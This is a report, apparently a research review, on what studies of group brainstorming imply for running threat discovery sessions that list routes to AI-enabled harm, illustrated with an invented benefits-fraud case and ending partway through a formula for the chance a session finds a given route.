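# What research on group idea generation says about designing threat discovery sessions for AI

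## What a threat discovery session must produce and how idea-generation studies measure it

Research on group idea generation examines how people come up with ideas, alone and together. Psychologists and management researchers have done this work for almost seventy years, mostly by giving students a harmless question and counting their answers. A threat discovery session is also idea generation. It is a planned exercise in which people list harm routes before anyone ranks or tests them. A harm route is a sequence of steps by which an AI system, misused or misbehaving, could lead to serious harm. Some of the routes worth finding have never been written down.

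Engineers ran sessions like these long before AI developers needed them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes two standard methods. In hazard identification, or HAZID, a team brainstorms early in a project about what could go wrong, what might trigger it and which safeguards exist. In the structured what-if technique, or SWIFT, the team works through guidewords such as "timing" and "amount" and asks a "what if" question about each. Unlike a pump, a general-purpose model has no short list of intended uses. Ziosi and colleagues warn that general-purpose AI strains these methods because engineers developed them for bounded systems that behave predictably.

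### Why developers and regulators need lists of harm routes

In risk management, a team normally plans, identifies the risks, analyses them, decides whether they are acceptable, and then reduces them. If the team misses a risk at the identification step, it will not analyse or guard against that risk later unless luck or an accident reveals it.

The dependence is easiest to see with capability tests, which measure what a model can do and which AI developers rely on heavily. To build a test for a particular danger, a developer has to pick a step in some harm route where a model's help would matter, then write tasks that resemble it. So the developer can build tests only for routes that someone has already listed. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, treat capability scores as an input to a model of risk and object to using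 them as the result. They also find that developers tend to quantify whatever they can measure, when a causal account of how harm would happen should set the priorities. Published scenarios usually stay within one domain, such as cyberattacks, and rarely cover the whole chain from hazard to harm.

Open-ended testing is a partial exception, because testers who explore a model without a fixed target can find behaviour that nobody predicted, though they see only the part of a harm route that runs through the model. For example, a tester can discover that a model forges a convincing letter from a landlord, but someone who knows a given agency has to say whether it pays out on such letters.

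European regulators' guidance calls for lists. Developers can voluntarily follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter concerns only the most capable models. In a statement that opens the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters wrote that they assumed about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the duties the chapter covers. According to the timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's power to enforce those duties began on 2 August 2026.

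Signatories to the Code commit to identifying "systemic risks", roughly large-scale harms specific to the most advanced models. They compile a list of candidate risks from five broad types (public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole) and add four risks that the Code specifies: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For each identified risk, they then develop scenarios, which are close to what this report calls harm routes. They must build their risk modelling on these scenarios and set acceptance criteria for each identified risk. The Code gives no procedure for generating the scenarios and requires only that their number and detail be "appropriate". It suggests expert panels as one way to gather information, along with web searches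 and literature reviews, but doesn't explain how to run a panel.

Company policies are thinner still. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for risk identification was 16%, and the highest was OpenAI's 32%. All twelve scored between 0 and 10% on committing to a process for finding risks outside the familiar categories. Nine of the twelve track only two to four kinds of risk, and most do not explain why they left others out. Cohere says it leaves out the risk of AI systems acting autonomously because existing studies often lack clear threat models. This reasoning is slightly circular, since nobody would write those threat models if every company followed it.

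These scores are based on published documents, and a company may do more or less in private than it publishes. Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a demanding benchmark. Their organisation, SaferAI, also helped G42, one of the twelve companies, write its policy, and Anthropic has since replaced the version they scored. Still, all twelve companies scored near zero on unknown risks, so that result does not depend on how the scorers treated any one of them. Ziosi and colleagues also write that most organisations in the wider field do not systematically enumerate misuse scenarios, though they state this in passing and give no count.

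Several research groups maintain taxonomies of AI risks or databases of incidents, and a developer could copy threats from these instead of generating its own. Ziosi and colleagues see uses for both but name a weakness in each. A taxonomy can give a misleading sense of completeness. Incident databases rely largely on voluntary reports, so they over-represent events that caught the public's attention, and they cannot contain events that have never happened.

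### A running example: fraud against a benefits agency

The following sections use one invented case. A government agency pays housing and disability benefits. Twelve specialists have three hours to list ways someone could use AI to defraud it. Two of them investigate benefit fraud, two assess claims, two work in software security and two in machine learning. The other four are a document examiner, a payments analyst, a benefits lawyer and a former manager of the agency's telephone helpline. They hand over their list at the end, and a separate team later ranks and tests the entries.

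Almost anybody would think of some routes, such as having a language model write hundreds of claims for tenants who do not exist, each in a different voice. Other routes are expert-dependent, which means that only someone with particular specialist knowledge is likely to think of them. For example, if the agency pays emergency advances before it checks the paperwork, and only the claims assessors know this, then the two assessors in the room are probably the only people who would think of a route that exploits the advances.

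The session's success is measured by its coverage, the share of all relevant harm routes that it lists. If 80 routes existed and the twelve specialists listed 60 of them, coverage would be 75%. In practice nobody knows the total number of routes, and a later section covers the formulas for estimating it.

Existing frameworks would give the twelve little to start from. Fraud is not one of the four risks fixed in the European Commission's Code. A developer would have to identify it through the Code's open list, which includes economic security as an example, and even then it might not count as systemic. Stelling and colleagues record that Meta's policy includes widespread economic damage from fraud and scams, but the victims in that entry are individuals and corporations.

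### What a laboratory study does and what it counts

Brainstorming originally meant a method with four rules, popularised in the 1950s by Alex Osborn, an American advertising executive: nobody criticises an idea during the session, wild ideas are welcome, the group tries for as many ideas as possible, and members combine and improve on each other's ideas. Osborn believed that an average person would think of twice as many ideas in such a group as alone, a claim psychologists could test.

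In a typical test, an experimenter recruits students, reads them Osborn's rules and gives them 12 to 15 minutes on an everyday question. Early studies asked how to attract more tourists, or what would follow if everybody had an extra thumb. The experimenter then assigns the students at random to one of two arrangements. In an interactive group, often of four people, they generate ideas together and hear or read what the others contribute. In a nominal group, the same number of people work alone, and the experimenter pools their ideas afterwards and removes the duplicates. (The nominal group technique is a different thing, a meeting procedure with a confusingly similar name.)

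Pooling the ideas of people who work alone makes the comparison fair, since four people will nearly always produce more ideas than one. Say four students working alone write ten ideas each, and 12 of the 40 repeat something another student wrote. The nominal group's score is 28, and an interactive group of four has to beat 28 to show that talking helped. Interactive groups usually fall short, and in one early experiment they produced about half as many ideas. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) reports four experiments run to find out why.

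Studies count ideas and also have raters judge each one, often on a five-point scale for originality, feasibility or both. Ideally, the raters do not know which arrangement a list came from. The counts and ratings yield five measures, which can rank groups differently. In an invented example, Group A lists 30 distinct ideas, with 14 scored 2, 12 scored 3 and 4 scored 4. Group B lists 15, with 3 scored 2, 6 scored 3 and 6 scored 4.

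| Measure | How researchers compute it | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of distinct ideas | Count the ideas after removing duplicates | 30 | 15 |
| Total quality | Add up all the ratings | 80 | 48 |
| Average quality | Divide total quality by the number of distinct ideas | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Number of good ideas | Count the ideas at or above a cutoff, here 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Number of rare ideas | Count the ideas that few other participants in the study had | 3 | 1 |

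Group A does better on three measures and Group B on two. Total quality equals the number of ideas times their average quality, so it rises with every idea a group adds, even a weak one. Average quality falls when a group adds ideas that score below its current average. If Group B added five ideas scored 2, its average would drop from 3.2 to 2.9, although it would still have all its earlier ideas. The number of good ideas avoids both problems but depends on where the researcher sets the cutoff. With a cutoff of 3, Group A would lead by 16 to 12. The claim that one method "produced better ideas" is therefore unclear unless it specifies the measure.

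According to the review chapter *Beyond productivity loss in brainstorming groups*, researchers in the first of the field's three phases compared interactive and nominal groups by the number of distinct ideas they produced. Later work also measured quality. *Why brainstorming in groups impairs creativity* reports that groups come up with fewer ideas than individuals, and fewer good ones.

The number of rare ideas seems closest to what a threat discovery session must produce. An idea counts as rare if few other students in the same study gave it. A rare idea can be ingenious or silly, so some researchers count only ideas that are both rare and good. Rarity also depends on who takes part. The emergency-advance route would be rare among the twelve specialists but common among claims assessors. None of the laboratory measures in the table measures coverage, because a question about extra thumbs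 has no complete set of right answers to compare a list with.

### How the two tasks differ

The following sections check whether each laboratory finding still holds given six differences between the students' task and the specialists' task: the stakes, the knowledge needed, the number of valid answers, the consequences of a missed threat, the consequences of a false idea, and the danger of the ideas themselves.

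The most obvious difference is the stakes. A student who comes up with no ideas in 12 minutes loses nothing, but the specialists' list may determine what a developer tests and what the agency guards against. The specialists also have employers and professional reputations to consider.

A threat discovery session depends on what its participants know, whereas any student can answer the tourist question about as well as any other. That is why experimenters can assign people to groups at random when they use the tourist question. In the benefits session, replacing the two claims assessors with two more engineers would change which routes the group could find. The knowledge need not be technical. Besides expert panels, the European Commission's Code includes interviews with lay people, some of them from vulnerable groups, to learn how models affect them.

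The question about tourists has unlimited acceptable answers, and nobody expects a complete list. A harm route is valid only if the fraudster can carry out every step and the agency is actually exposed to it, so there are fewer valid answers, but their number is unknown. Participants cannot tell whether they have found nearly all the valid routes or only a tenth.

A missed idea doesn't matter to the students' experimenter, because another good idea does just as well, but one harm route can't replace another. If nobody lists the emergency-advance route, listing twenty ways to forge a tenancy agreement won't protect the agency against it. Stelling and colleagues give another reason to worry about misses with frontier AI in particular. Aviation and nuclear power improved largely by learning from accidents, but some AI harms could be irreversible or global, leaving little chance to learn from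 them afterwards.

False ideas also have a cost, because after a threat discovery session someone has to check them, whereas in the laboratory they lower the average rating. Reviewers can reject most bad entries after a few minutes' thought, but a plausible one can need much more work. Signatories to the Code have to gather information on each identified risk, run evaluations, and model and estimate the risk. Ziosi and colleagues note that realistic evaluations are often slow and expensive. As a rough calculation, suppose that checking an entry costs €300 and that leaving a real route unlisted would cost the agency €2 million. Checking is then worthwhile if the chance that the entry is real exceeds 300 ÷ 2,000,000, or about 1 in 6,700. This assumes that the check recognises a real route and leads to a fix, and that the reviewers have time for every entry, which they would not with a list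 of several thousand.

Unlike ideas about tourists, a good list of ways to defraud the agency could help someone defraud it, so the organisers have to decide who attends, who keeps the notes and what leaves the room. The Code's drafters faced a similar problem with outside evaluators. A signatory's disclosure procedure normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days, but a longer delay is possible if disclosure would materially increase the risk. Twelve specialists would probably talk freely about benefit fraud, but in a session on biological weapons, some of the people with the most to contribute may have legal or professional duties to keep quiet.

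## Why groups that take turns speaking produce fewer ideas

Taylor, Berry and Block published the first test of Osborn's claim in 1958. Ninety-six men followed his four rules on the same three problems, half of them in twelve groups of four and the other half alone. The researchers then randomly sorted the 48 men who had worked alone into twelve nominal groups of four. These nominal groups produced nearly twice as many different ideas as the groups that had talked, roughly the reverse of what Osborn had predicted. They also had more unique ideas and scored higher on three measures that weighted ideas by quality. Renzulli, Owen and Callahan (1974) report in *Fluency, flexibility, and originality as a function of group size* that Taylor and his co-authors suspected that people who talk together steer one another's thinking in similar directions.

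In 1987 Diehl and Stroebe listed 22 such experiments. Nominal groups produced more ideas in 18 of them and tied in the other four. All four ties involved pairs, though nominal groups won a fifth experiment with pairs. Most of the experiments used groups of three or four. In 1970 Bouchard and Hare tested groups of five, seven and nine and found that the gap widened as the groups grew. None of the listed experiments tested a group as large as the twelve specialists in the benefits example.

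The results on quality are more mixed. Nominal groups scored higher in all six comparisons of total quality, mostly because they listed more ideas. Results for average quality, good ideas and original ideas conflicted, sometimes within a single study. The 22 experiments establish only that groups that take turns speaking produce fewer ideas, and psychologists proposed three explanations for this.

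### Free riding, evaluation apprehension and production blocking

People in a group may free ride, leaving the work to others, because nobody can tell who contributed what or because their own ideas seem dispensable when so many others are thinking. Harkins and Petty tested the second explanation in 1982. They asked people in groups to write uses for an object on cards and drop the cards into a shared box, so that nobody could trace a card to its writer. People who believed that each member had a different object wrote more ideas than people who believed that everyone had the same one.

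Evaluation apprehension means holding ideas back for fear of how others will judge them. Osborn banned criticism to prevent this, but people can still wonder what the others think.

Production blocking is the loss of ideas when people must wait their turn to express them. Until 1987 the evidence for it was indirect. Bouchard and Hare's result fits production blocking, because people wait longer in bigger groups, but it also fits free riding, because each member is harder to identify and less needed.

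Diehl and Stroebe therefore varied the suspected causes. To test free riding, they gave 48 boys from a German high school 15 minutes to suggest ways of improving relations between Germans and foreign workers. They told half of the boys that they would assess each boy's output separately, and the other half that they would assess only the pooled output of four. If free riding caused the shortfall, separate assessment should have removed it. Talking groups averaged 32 ideas under separate assessment and 24 under pooled assessment, while nominal groups averaged 84 and 65. Separate assessment raised output, but the talking groups still produced fewer than half as many ideas as the nominal groups. Whether the boys talked or worked alone accounted for 83% of the variation in scores, and the form of assessment for 8%.

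Evaluation apprehension did not explain the gap either. People working alone produced fewer ideas when they expected to be judged, but that expectation did not significantly change the difference between talking and nominal groups.

### The experiment with lights and separate rooms

Researchers can't remove waiting from an ordinary conversation, so in their fourth experiment Diehl and Stroebe added it to solitary work. If waiting explains why groups produce fewer ideas, people in separate rooms who have to take turns should do about as badly as a group around a table.

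They recruited 60 psychology students in groups of four and asked how Germany could reduce unemployment. Some groups sat together and talked, and others worked alone in separate rooms. The remaining students also sat in separate rooms, but each had a microphone and a display of four lights, one for each member of the group. When a student spoke, a sensor switched on that student's light on every display, and the light went off after 1.5 seconds of silence. Everyone practised on another topic for eight minutes and then had 15 minutes for the unemployment question.

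Some of the students with lights had to wait until all the lights were off before speaking, and they heard the others through earphones. Some had to wait in the same way but had no earphones. The rest could see the lights but were told to ignore them and speak whenever they liked.

| Arrangement | Had to wait to speak? | Heard the others? | Average number of different ideas per four people |
|---|---|---|---|
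| Together, talking | Yes | Yes | 55.67 |
| Separate rooms, lights and earphones | Yes | Yes | 37.67 |
| Separate rooms, lights only | Yes | No | 45.67 |
| Separate rooms, lights to ignore | No | No | 102.67 |
| Alone, no lights | No | No | 106.00 |

Students who had to wait produced about half as many ideas as those who did not, whether or not they could hear anyone. Those who took turns without earphones could not hear other people's ideas and knew that nobody in their group was listening, so neither distraction nor fear of the group's judgement could have held them back. Students who were told to ignore the lights had the same display and did almost as well as those with no display, so the lights themselves were not the problem. Every student expected an individual assessment, so the temptation to free ride was the same throughout. The difference between arrangements with waiting and those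 without accounted for 96% of the variation among the five arrangements.

Sixty students make only fifteen groups, so each average in the table comes from three groups. That was enough to show a difference as large as the one between 46 and 103, but not to show whether hearing the others reduces the number of ideas (37.67 against 45.67), or whether talking face to face produces more ideas than taking turns by intercom. The evidence that waiting matters is therefore much stronger than the evidence that hearing other people's ideas does not. A larger experiment, reported in the master's thesis *The Effects of Evaluation and Production Blocking* (1992), supports the main result. In it, 171 psychology students worked in groups of three. Groups with little blocking generated significantly more ideas, and evaluation by outsiders had no significant harmful effect.

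A shortage of speaking time cannot explain the result. In the groups that sat together, talk of all kinds filled 73% of the 15 minutes, leaving about four minutes of silence. The students also rated the time as sufficient. Diehl and Stroebe later gave talking groups extra time to make up for the waiting, but the groups still did not catch up with people working alone.

### Why waiting costs ideas

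Diehl and Stroebe suggested two reasons in 1987 but tested neither directly. People can hold only a few ideas in short-term memory, so someone waiting to speak may have no room to develop new ones. They also suggested that a person alone with a microphone feels obliged to fill the time, whereas a group member can sit back while others talk.

Bernard Nijstad and Wolfgang Stroebe developed the point about memory into a model called SIAM ("search for ideas in associative memory"), which they set out in *How the group affects the mind* (2006). In this model, a person generates ideas by searching memory repeatedly, and each search has two stages. The person first recalls knowledge that bears on the problem (knowledge activation), then uses it to form ideas (idea production). When attempts begin to fail, the person calls up different knowledge or gives up.

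Suppose the payments analyst at the benefits agency starts thinking about how claimants change their bank details. With that procedure in mind, she might quickly see several ways to exploit it, such as a cloned voice on the telephone helpline, a forged letter from a bank, or a flood of plausible emails requesting changes. But if she thinks of the cloned voice while two colleagues are discussing tenancy agreements, she might have to hold on to the idea for five minutes before describing it. By then she may have lost the train of thought that would have led to the forged letter, and she would have to recall the whole procedure to get it back.

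*How the group affects the mind* reports that turn-taking interferes with both knowledge activation and idea production. *Why brainstorming in groups impairs creativity* reports that long waits interfere with idea production, while waits of unpredictable length interfere mainly with knowledge activation, which takes more effort. Unpredictable waits may have this effect because a person who could get a chance to speak at any second has to keep listening for a gap and cannot become absorbed in a new line of thought.

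Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx (2003), in *Production blocking and idea generation*, tested the effects of delay in three experiments. Each participant worked alone at a computer that simulated the wait between having an idea and expressing it. Long delays made people's search for ideas less organised, and unpredictable delays made it less flexible. In this literature, people with an organised search tend to follow one idea with another of the same kind, and people with a flexible search cover many kinds. Since participants worked alone, the delays could cause these effects without a conversation.

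In a threat discovery session, losing flexibility is probably worse than losing organisation, because listing more routes of a familiar kind doesn't make up for missing another kind entirely.

The distinction between long and unpredictable waits also suggests that groups that have to talk could do modestly better by speaking in a fixed order. In a 1972 study, Bouchard made some groups do this, with members saying "pass" if they had nothing to offer, and these groups produced more ideas. Diehl and Stroebe attributed the gain to less free riding, since everyone could see who passed. The memory model suggests it could also come from people knowing roughly when their turn will come. Bouchard's result cannot separate the two explanations, and people in a fixed order still have to wait.

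In Nijstad and Stroebe's model, hearing other people's ideas can get in the way, but it can also help someone recall relevant knowledge. Talking groups may therefore gain something from listening but lose more from waiting to speak. If so, the obvious thing to try is letting people see one another's ideas without having to wait.

### The dispute over the 1991 meta-analysis

Not everybody accepted blocking as the main cause. In 1991 Mullen, Johnson and Salas published a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of the results of earlier experiments. They confirmed that talking groups do worse than nominal groups in both the number and the quality of ideas. They then looked for conditions under which the loss was larger and found four:

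- The group was larger.
- The experimenter was present.
- Participants spoke their ideas into a tape recorder instead of writing them down.
- The researchers compared the group with people who were truly alone, and not with people who worked separately in one another's company.

Mullen and his co-authors concluded that this pattern fitted social explanations, such as unease in front of others, very well. They thought it fitted blocking only marginally and contradicted the economic explanation, free riding.

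Stroebe and Diehl objected that the method could not support this conclusion about causes. Every talking group works under blocking and no nominal group does, so comparing the size of the gap across studies cannot show the effect of blocking. It can show that group size or an experimenter's presence makes the gap somewhat larger or smaller, but not what created the gap. Stroebe and Diehl also doubted that a meta-analysis would add much in a field with few studies, little variation in conditions and consistent results.

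Their objection seems right about the main cause, because the experiment with lights varied blocking directly and the meta-analysis did not. The four conditions still matter, however. Blocking could also explain the effects of two of them, group size and speaking instead of writing. The other two are harder to explain by blocking and suggest that the presence of other people itself reduces the number of ideas. The organisers of a threat discovery session do not have to settle the argument, since people who write alone avoid both the waiting and the company.

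### Writing and typing instead of talking

The simplest remedy is to have people write down their own ideas. Street found in 1974 that groups of three produced more ideas when each member did this than when they dictated their ideas to a member who recorded them. Diehl and Stroebe went further, recommending that people develop ideas alone and then meet to discuss and evaluate them. Several meeting procedures, including the nominal group technique, begin with silent writing for this reason.

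Electronic brainstorming is meant to let people exchange ideas without taking turns. Each participant types at a computer, and the software shows every entry on the other screens. People can contribute at any time and read the others' entries when it suits them. Several research programmes, including Dennis and Valacich's, found that groups working this way do better than groups that talk face to face.

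Nominal groups, whose members work alone, are a harder comparison for electronic groups, and the results depend on group size. In 1993 Dennis and Valacich reported that electronic groups of twelve produced more ideas than nominal groups of twelve, but groups of six showed no such advantage. A later meta-analysis by DeRosa, Smith and Hantula found a similar pattern, in which large electronic groups beat nominal groups and small ones did not. Duplication is a plausible reason. When twelve people work alone, many of them write down the same obvious ideas, whereas people who can see those ideas on a screen can move on to others.

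In a 1994 review, however, Stroebe and Diehl concluded that even the most successful ways of overcoming blocking had only brought people up to the level they would have reached alone. *Electronic Brainstorming: The Illusion of Productivity*, a 1999 paper, disputed the claim that computers make groups more productive than the same people working separately. According to the review *Enhancing Collaborative Ideation in Organizations*, people in larger groups may also be less motivated because their own efforts seem dispensable, and they may lower their output to match weak contributors.

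For the twelve specialists, typing into a shared list and writing separately are close enough that the choice can rest on other considerations. A shared list might prevent some duplicates, but it also shows every harm route to all twelve people as soon as someone enters it, which may be unacceptable when the list itself is dangerous. Writing separately needs no software, and one person can remove the duplicates afterwards.

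*Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) proposes giving that clerical work to a language model. Participants first develop ideas privately with a model's help, then submit them to an anonymous pool. Before the group discusses the ideas, the model removes signs of who wrote what, groups near-duplicates and preserves unusual features. The design is based on the older experiments about blocking. In a threat discovery session, someone would have to check the grouping closely, because two harm routes can read almost identically but differ in the one step that makes one of them work. For example, a forged tenancy agreement sent with an ordinary claim and the same forgery sent with a request for an emergency advance are different threats to the agency.

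None of these methods feels as productive as a lively meeting. Stroebe and Diehl describe an "illusion of group effectivity", the persistent belief that discussion is a good way to generate ideas, and Byron reports that most organisations of any size still use group brainstorming. *How the group affects the mind* gives a possible reason for this belief. People enjoy generating ideas less when their attempts keep failing, and they are less likely to notice these failures in a group while others are talking. If so, the specialists' satisfaction after the session would be poor evidence of how many routes they had missed.

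### When ideas have to fit the evidence

Unlike ideas for attracting tourists, ideas about how an AI system could lead to harm have to fit the facts about that system. One experiment suggests that such constraints reduce the advantage of working alone.

McGlynn, McGurk and colleagues (2004), in *Brainstorming and task performance in groups constrained by evidence*, added brainstorming to a rule-induction task, in which people try to work out a hidden rule from evidence that accumulates over successive trials. Many rules are possible early on, but the evidence has ruled out most of them by the end. Talking and nominal groups of four brainstormed possible rules early in the task, late in it, or not at all. Nominal groups again outperformed talking groups, but, as the researchers had predicted, their lead was smaller when groups brainstormed late, with a large amount of evidence to consider.

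This is likely because people under tight constraints have fewer ideas to express, so they get in one another's way less often. The effect on the task was small. Brainstorming did not generally help groups find the rule, although groups that brainstormed together early reached more correct hypotheses than groups that did so late. Members of both kinds of group thought brainstorming together worked better.

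A threat discovery session probably passes through both conditions. At the start, the specialists are asking how anyone could defraud the agency, a question with many possible answers, so talking should suppress the most ideas. Later they may ask whether a specific route could get past the agency's identity checks, which the claims assessors can answer in a sentence. Talking then suppresses fewer ideas and may save someone from pursuing a route that cannot work. This is a reason to have participants write separately first and talk afterwards, as Diehl and Stroebe recommended for other reasons.

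### Whether blocking should occur in threat discovery sessions

Blocking should also occur when the stakes are high, although some other laboratory findings may depend on students having little reason to care. It happens because people speak one at a time and have to hold their ideas in memory while they wait, however motivated they are.

The size of the effect is less certain. If the twelve specialists talked for three hours and shared the time equally, each would speak for 15 minutes and listen for 165. Their ideas would also take longer to explain than the students' did. A harm route with four steps may take two minutes, whereas the groups that sat together in the experiment with lights needed about 12 seconds of talk for each different idea. Both points suggest more blocking than in the laboratory. But specialists on a difficult problem will have ideas less often than students listing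 ways to reduce unemployment, so they will less often have an idea while someone else is speaking. They can also take notes, which would preserve an idea that has already formed but would not restore the attention spent on listening.

Of these explanations, free riding is the most likely to matter more outside the laboratory. Diehl and Stroebe argued that it mattered little in their experiments because the task took almost no effort and the students had to stay for the full time. Working out a harm route takes effort, and a specialist may have private reasons to let somebody else describe a weakness in a former employer's system. In the experiment with cards in a shared box, people wrote more when they thought nobody else had their object, so the organisers could give each specialist a separate part of the agency's process to attack first, such as the helpline, the document checks or the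 payment run. The two claims assessors might both take emergency advances, since nobody else in the room is likely to notice if one of them misses something.

Direct evidence from AI is still limited. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) compared different kinds of AI help for people brainstorming about the effects of AI systems. It lists small groups, large organisational sessions and exchanges in which people contribute at different times among the arrangements still to be tested. It also found that AI help was less effective for uncommon uses that require expert knowledge, such as medical AI, so a chatbot may be a poor substitute for the two claims assessors.

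## Whether more ideas bring more rare ones

People who write alone produce longer lists than people who take turns speaking. Whether the longer list is more useful depends on what it is for. A company naming a product needs only the single best idea, while a charity with money for ten projects wants many good ones. The benefits agency wants to identify as many routes to fraud as possible, because a fraudster needs only one that nobody listed.

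Two sessions can produce the same number of good ideas but differ widely in coverage, the share of workable harm routes they find. Suppose each session lists 20 routes that would work. If one agency is exposed to 25 such routes and the other to 200, coverage is 80% in the first session and 10% in the second. The quality of the best idea doesn't show coverage either, since the specialists might find the most expensive fraud and still miss dozens of cheaper ones.

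Most brainstorming experiments concern the other two aims, because the questions they ask participants have no complete set of right answers. The most useful evidence on coverage comes from software testing and product development.

### The best idea in a longer list

The best idea on a longer list tends to be better, even when the ideas are no better on average. For example, if one idea in a hundred is outstanding, a list of 50 has a 39% chance of containing at least one, and a list of 100 has a 63% chance.

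The general argument treats the quality of each idea as a random draw. If F(z) is the chance that one idea scores z or less, the chance that all n ideas score z or less is F(z) multiplied by itself n times. This chance shrinks as n grows, so the best score tends to rise. If quality follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, the expected best idea lies this far above the average:

| Number of ideas | Expected best idea, in standard deviations above the average |
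|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 25 | 1.97 |
| 50 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 200 | 2.75 |

Going from 50 ideas to 100 doubles the work but raises the expected score of the best idea by only 0.26 standard deviations. A wider spread of quality can raise that score more than a longer list can. If ideas average 5 on a ten-point scale with a standard deviation of 1, the best of 100 ideas has an expected score of 7.5. With a standard deviation of 1.5, the best of 50 ideas has an expected score of 8.4.

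These figures assume a bell curve, in which extreme values are very rare. In a Gumbel distribution, which has a longer upper tail, each doubling of the list raises the expected highest value by about 0.54 standard deviations, no matter how long the list already is. The damage from fraud probably has a long upper tail too, since a few schemes cost far more than the rest. Someone looking only for the worst route would therefore have more reason to keep going than the table suggests.

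In *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010) applied this reasoning to companies that develop products. They argued that most would prefer one outstanding idea and 99 bad ones to 100 decent ones, and that earlier experiments had ignored this by measuring the number of ideas or their average quality.

The experiment involved 44 students from a product design course, all with some training in idea generation. They worked in groups of four, either together for 30 minutes or alone for 10 minutes and then together for 20. Every student tried both arrangements, once inventing sports products and once inventing products for student rooms. A panel of 41 business students rated the commercial value of the ideas, and 88 students rated how likely they would be to buy each product.

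| Average per group | Alone first, then together | Together throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Number of ideas | 28.45 | 11.82 |
| Commercial value, all ideas (1 to 10) | 4.79 | 4.52 |
| Commercial value, five best ideas | 6.03 | 5.18 |
| Likelihood of buying, all ideas (1 to 10) | 4.93 | 4.58 |
| Likelihood of buying, five best ideas | 6.20 | 5.30 |

Groups whose members began by working alone produced 2.4 times as many ideas (rounded up to about three times in the paper's text). Their lead in the quality of their five best ideas was roughly three times their lead in average quality, so comparing only averages would have missed most of the benefit. Ten minutes of working alone was enough to produce this benefit.

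The experiment was small, with eleven groups in each arrangement. Girotra and colleagues also do not mention removing duplicates from the four students' separate lists, so repetition may account for some of the lead in the number of ideas. Groups were poor at picking out their own best ideas, a problem discussed in a later section.

Girotra and colleagues also tested Osborn's advice to build on other people's ideas. Judges classified each idea by features such as product type and main benefit, then counted how many it shared with the previous idea. Groups that worked together throughout built on earlier ideas more often, but this did not produce more or better ideas. The result may not transfer fully to threat discovery. A product idea fits into a sentence or two, but a harm route has several steps, and a document examiner may know how to complete one that a payments analyst has started.

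### Does quantity breed quality?

Osborn wrote that "quantity breeds quality" and expected good ideas to become more frequent as a session went on. Later researchers mostly made the weaker assumption that the proportion of good ideas stays constant. If 8% of a group's ideas are good, 50 ideas would contain four good ones and 100 would contain eight.

Creativity researchers use a model called the equal odds baseline, in which each person's hit ratio, the share of their ideas that are good, does not change with the number of ideas they produce. Hit ratios can differ between people. *Strict Equal Odds* (2020) examines the stricter assumption that everyone has the same one.

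Some evidence supports Osborn's claim that quantity breeds quality. *Does quantity generate quality?* (2005) reports a study of 69 groups of three to eight people, in which a good idea had to be both original and useful. The correlation between the number of ideas and their quality was 0.893, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

However, Reinig and Briggs (2008), in *On The Relationship Between Idea-Quantity and Idea-Quality During Ideation*, argue that producing more ideas brings diminishing returns. They list some studies in which quantity and quality rose together and others that found no relationship. In a 1997 experiment by Briggs and other colleagues, the number of ideas correlated far more strongly with the number of bad ideas than with the number of good ones.

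In their own experiment, fourteen groups of five business students spent 40 minutes proposing remedies for a business school with overcrowded classrooms and declining job placements. The students typed their ideas anonymously on networked computers. Two experts scored each idea from 1 to 4 and gave a 4 only if the remedy was easy to carry out and would solve the problems completely without creating new ones. Groups listed about 38 ideas on average, of which 2.5 scored 4 and 24 scored 1.

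For each group, Reinig and Briggs plotted the running total of good ideas against the running total of all ideas. A line that bends downwards means that the rate of good ideas fell as the group produced more. When only ideas that scored 4 counted as good, the line bent downwards in all fourteen groups. The bend was significant in thirteen groups with a cutoff of 3 and in all fourteen with a cutoff of 2. At the two higher cutoffs, a curve that rises with the square root of the number of ideas fitted better than a straight line. On that curve, doubling the number of ideas gives only about 1.4 times as many good ones.

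The statistical tests probably overstate the certainty of these results because they treat the points in a running total as separate observations, even though each point includes all the earlier ones. Still, it is hard to explain by chance why all fourteen curves bend the same way.

The two studies are compatible. Across groups, those with long lists tend to have more good ideas, but a group's fortieth idea could still be less likely to be good than its fourth. Reinig and Briggs also note that many earlier sessions lasted only 5 to 15 minutes, perhaps too short for the rate of good ideas to fall noticeably.

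They offer two reasons for the decline, which their experiment could not separate. One is cognitive inertia, in which people get stuck on a few related thoughts and keep producing variations. The other is that some problems have a limited number of good answers, and a group can use them up. The twelve specialists might produce fewer good entries because few routes remain, in which case the session is nearly complete, or because everyone is still thinking about forged documents, in which case whole kinds of fraud may be missing. The next section covers how to tell the difference and when to stop.

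Studies disagree about quality partly because they measure it differently. Reinig, Briggs and Nunamaker (2007), in *On the Measurement of Ideation Quality*, examined the usual measures and used an experiment to illustrate how they differ. Total quality, for example, rises with the number of ideas almost by definition. Forthmann, in *Disentangling Quantity and Quality in the Assessment of Creative Productions*, also argues that researchers need to understand these technical details before they interpret any relationship between quantity and quality.

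### The chance that a session finds a given route

Coverage needs a different calculation, which starts with a single harm route. Let p₁ be the chance that the first participant lists it, p₂ the chance that the second does, and so on up to pₙ. The first participant misses the route with probability 1 − p₁ and the second with probability 1 − p₂. If the participants are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is the product of these probabilities. The session finds the route unless everybody misses it, so:

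P(found) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)...(1 − pₙ)

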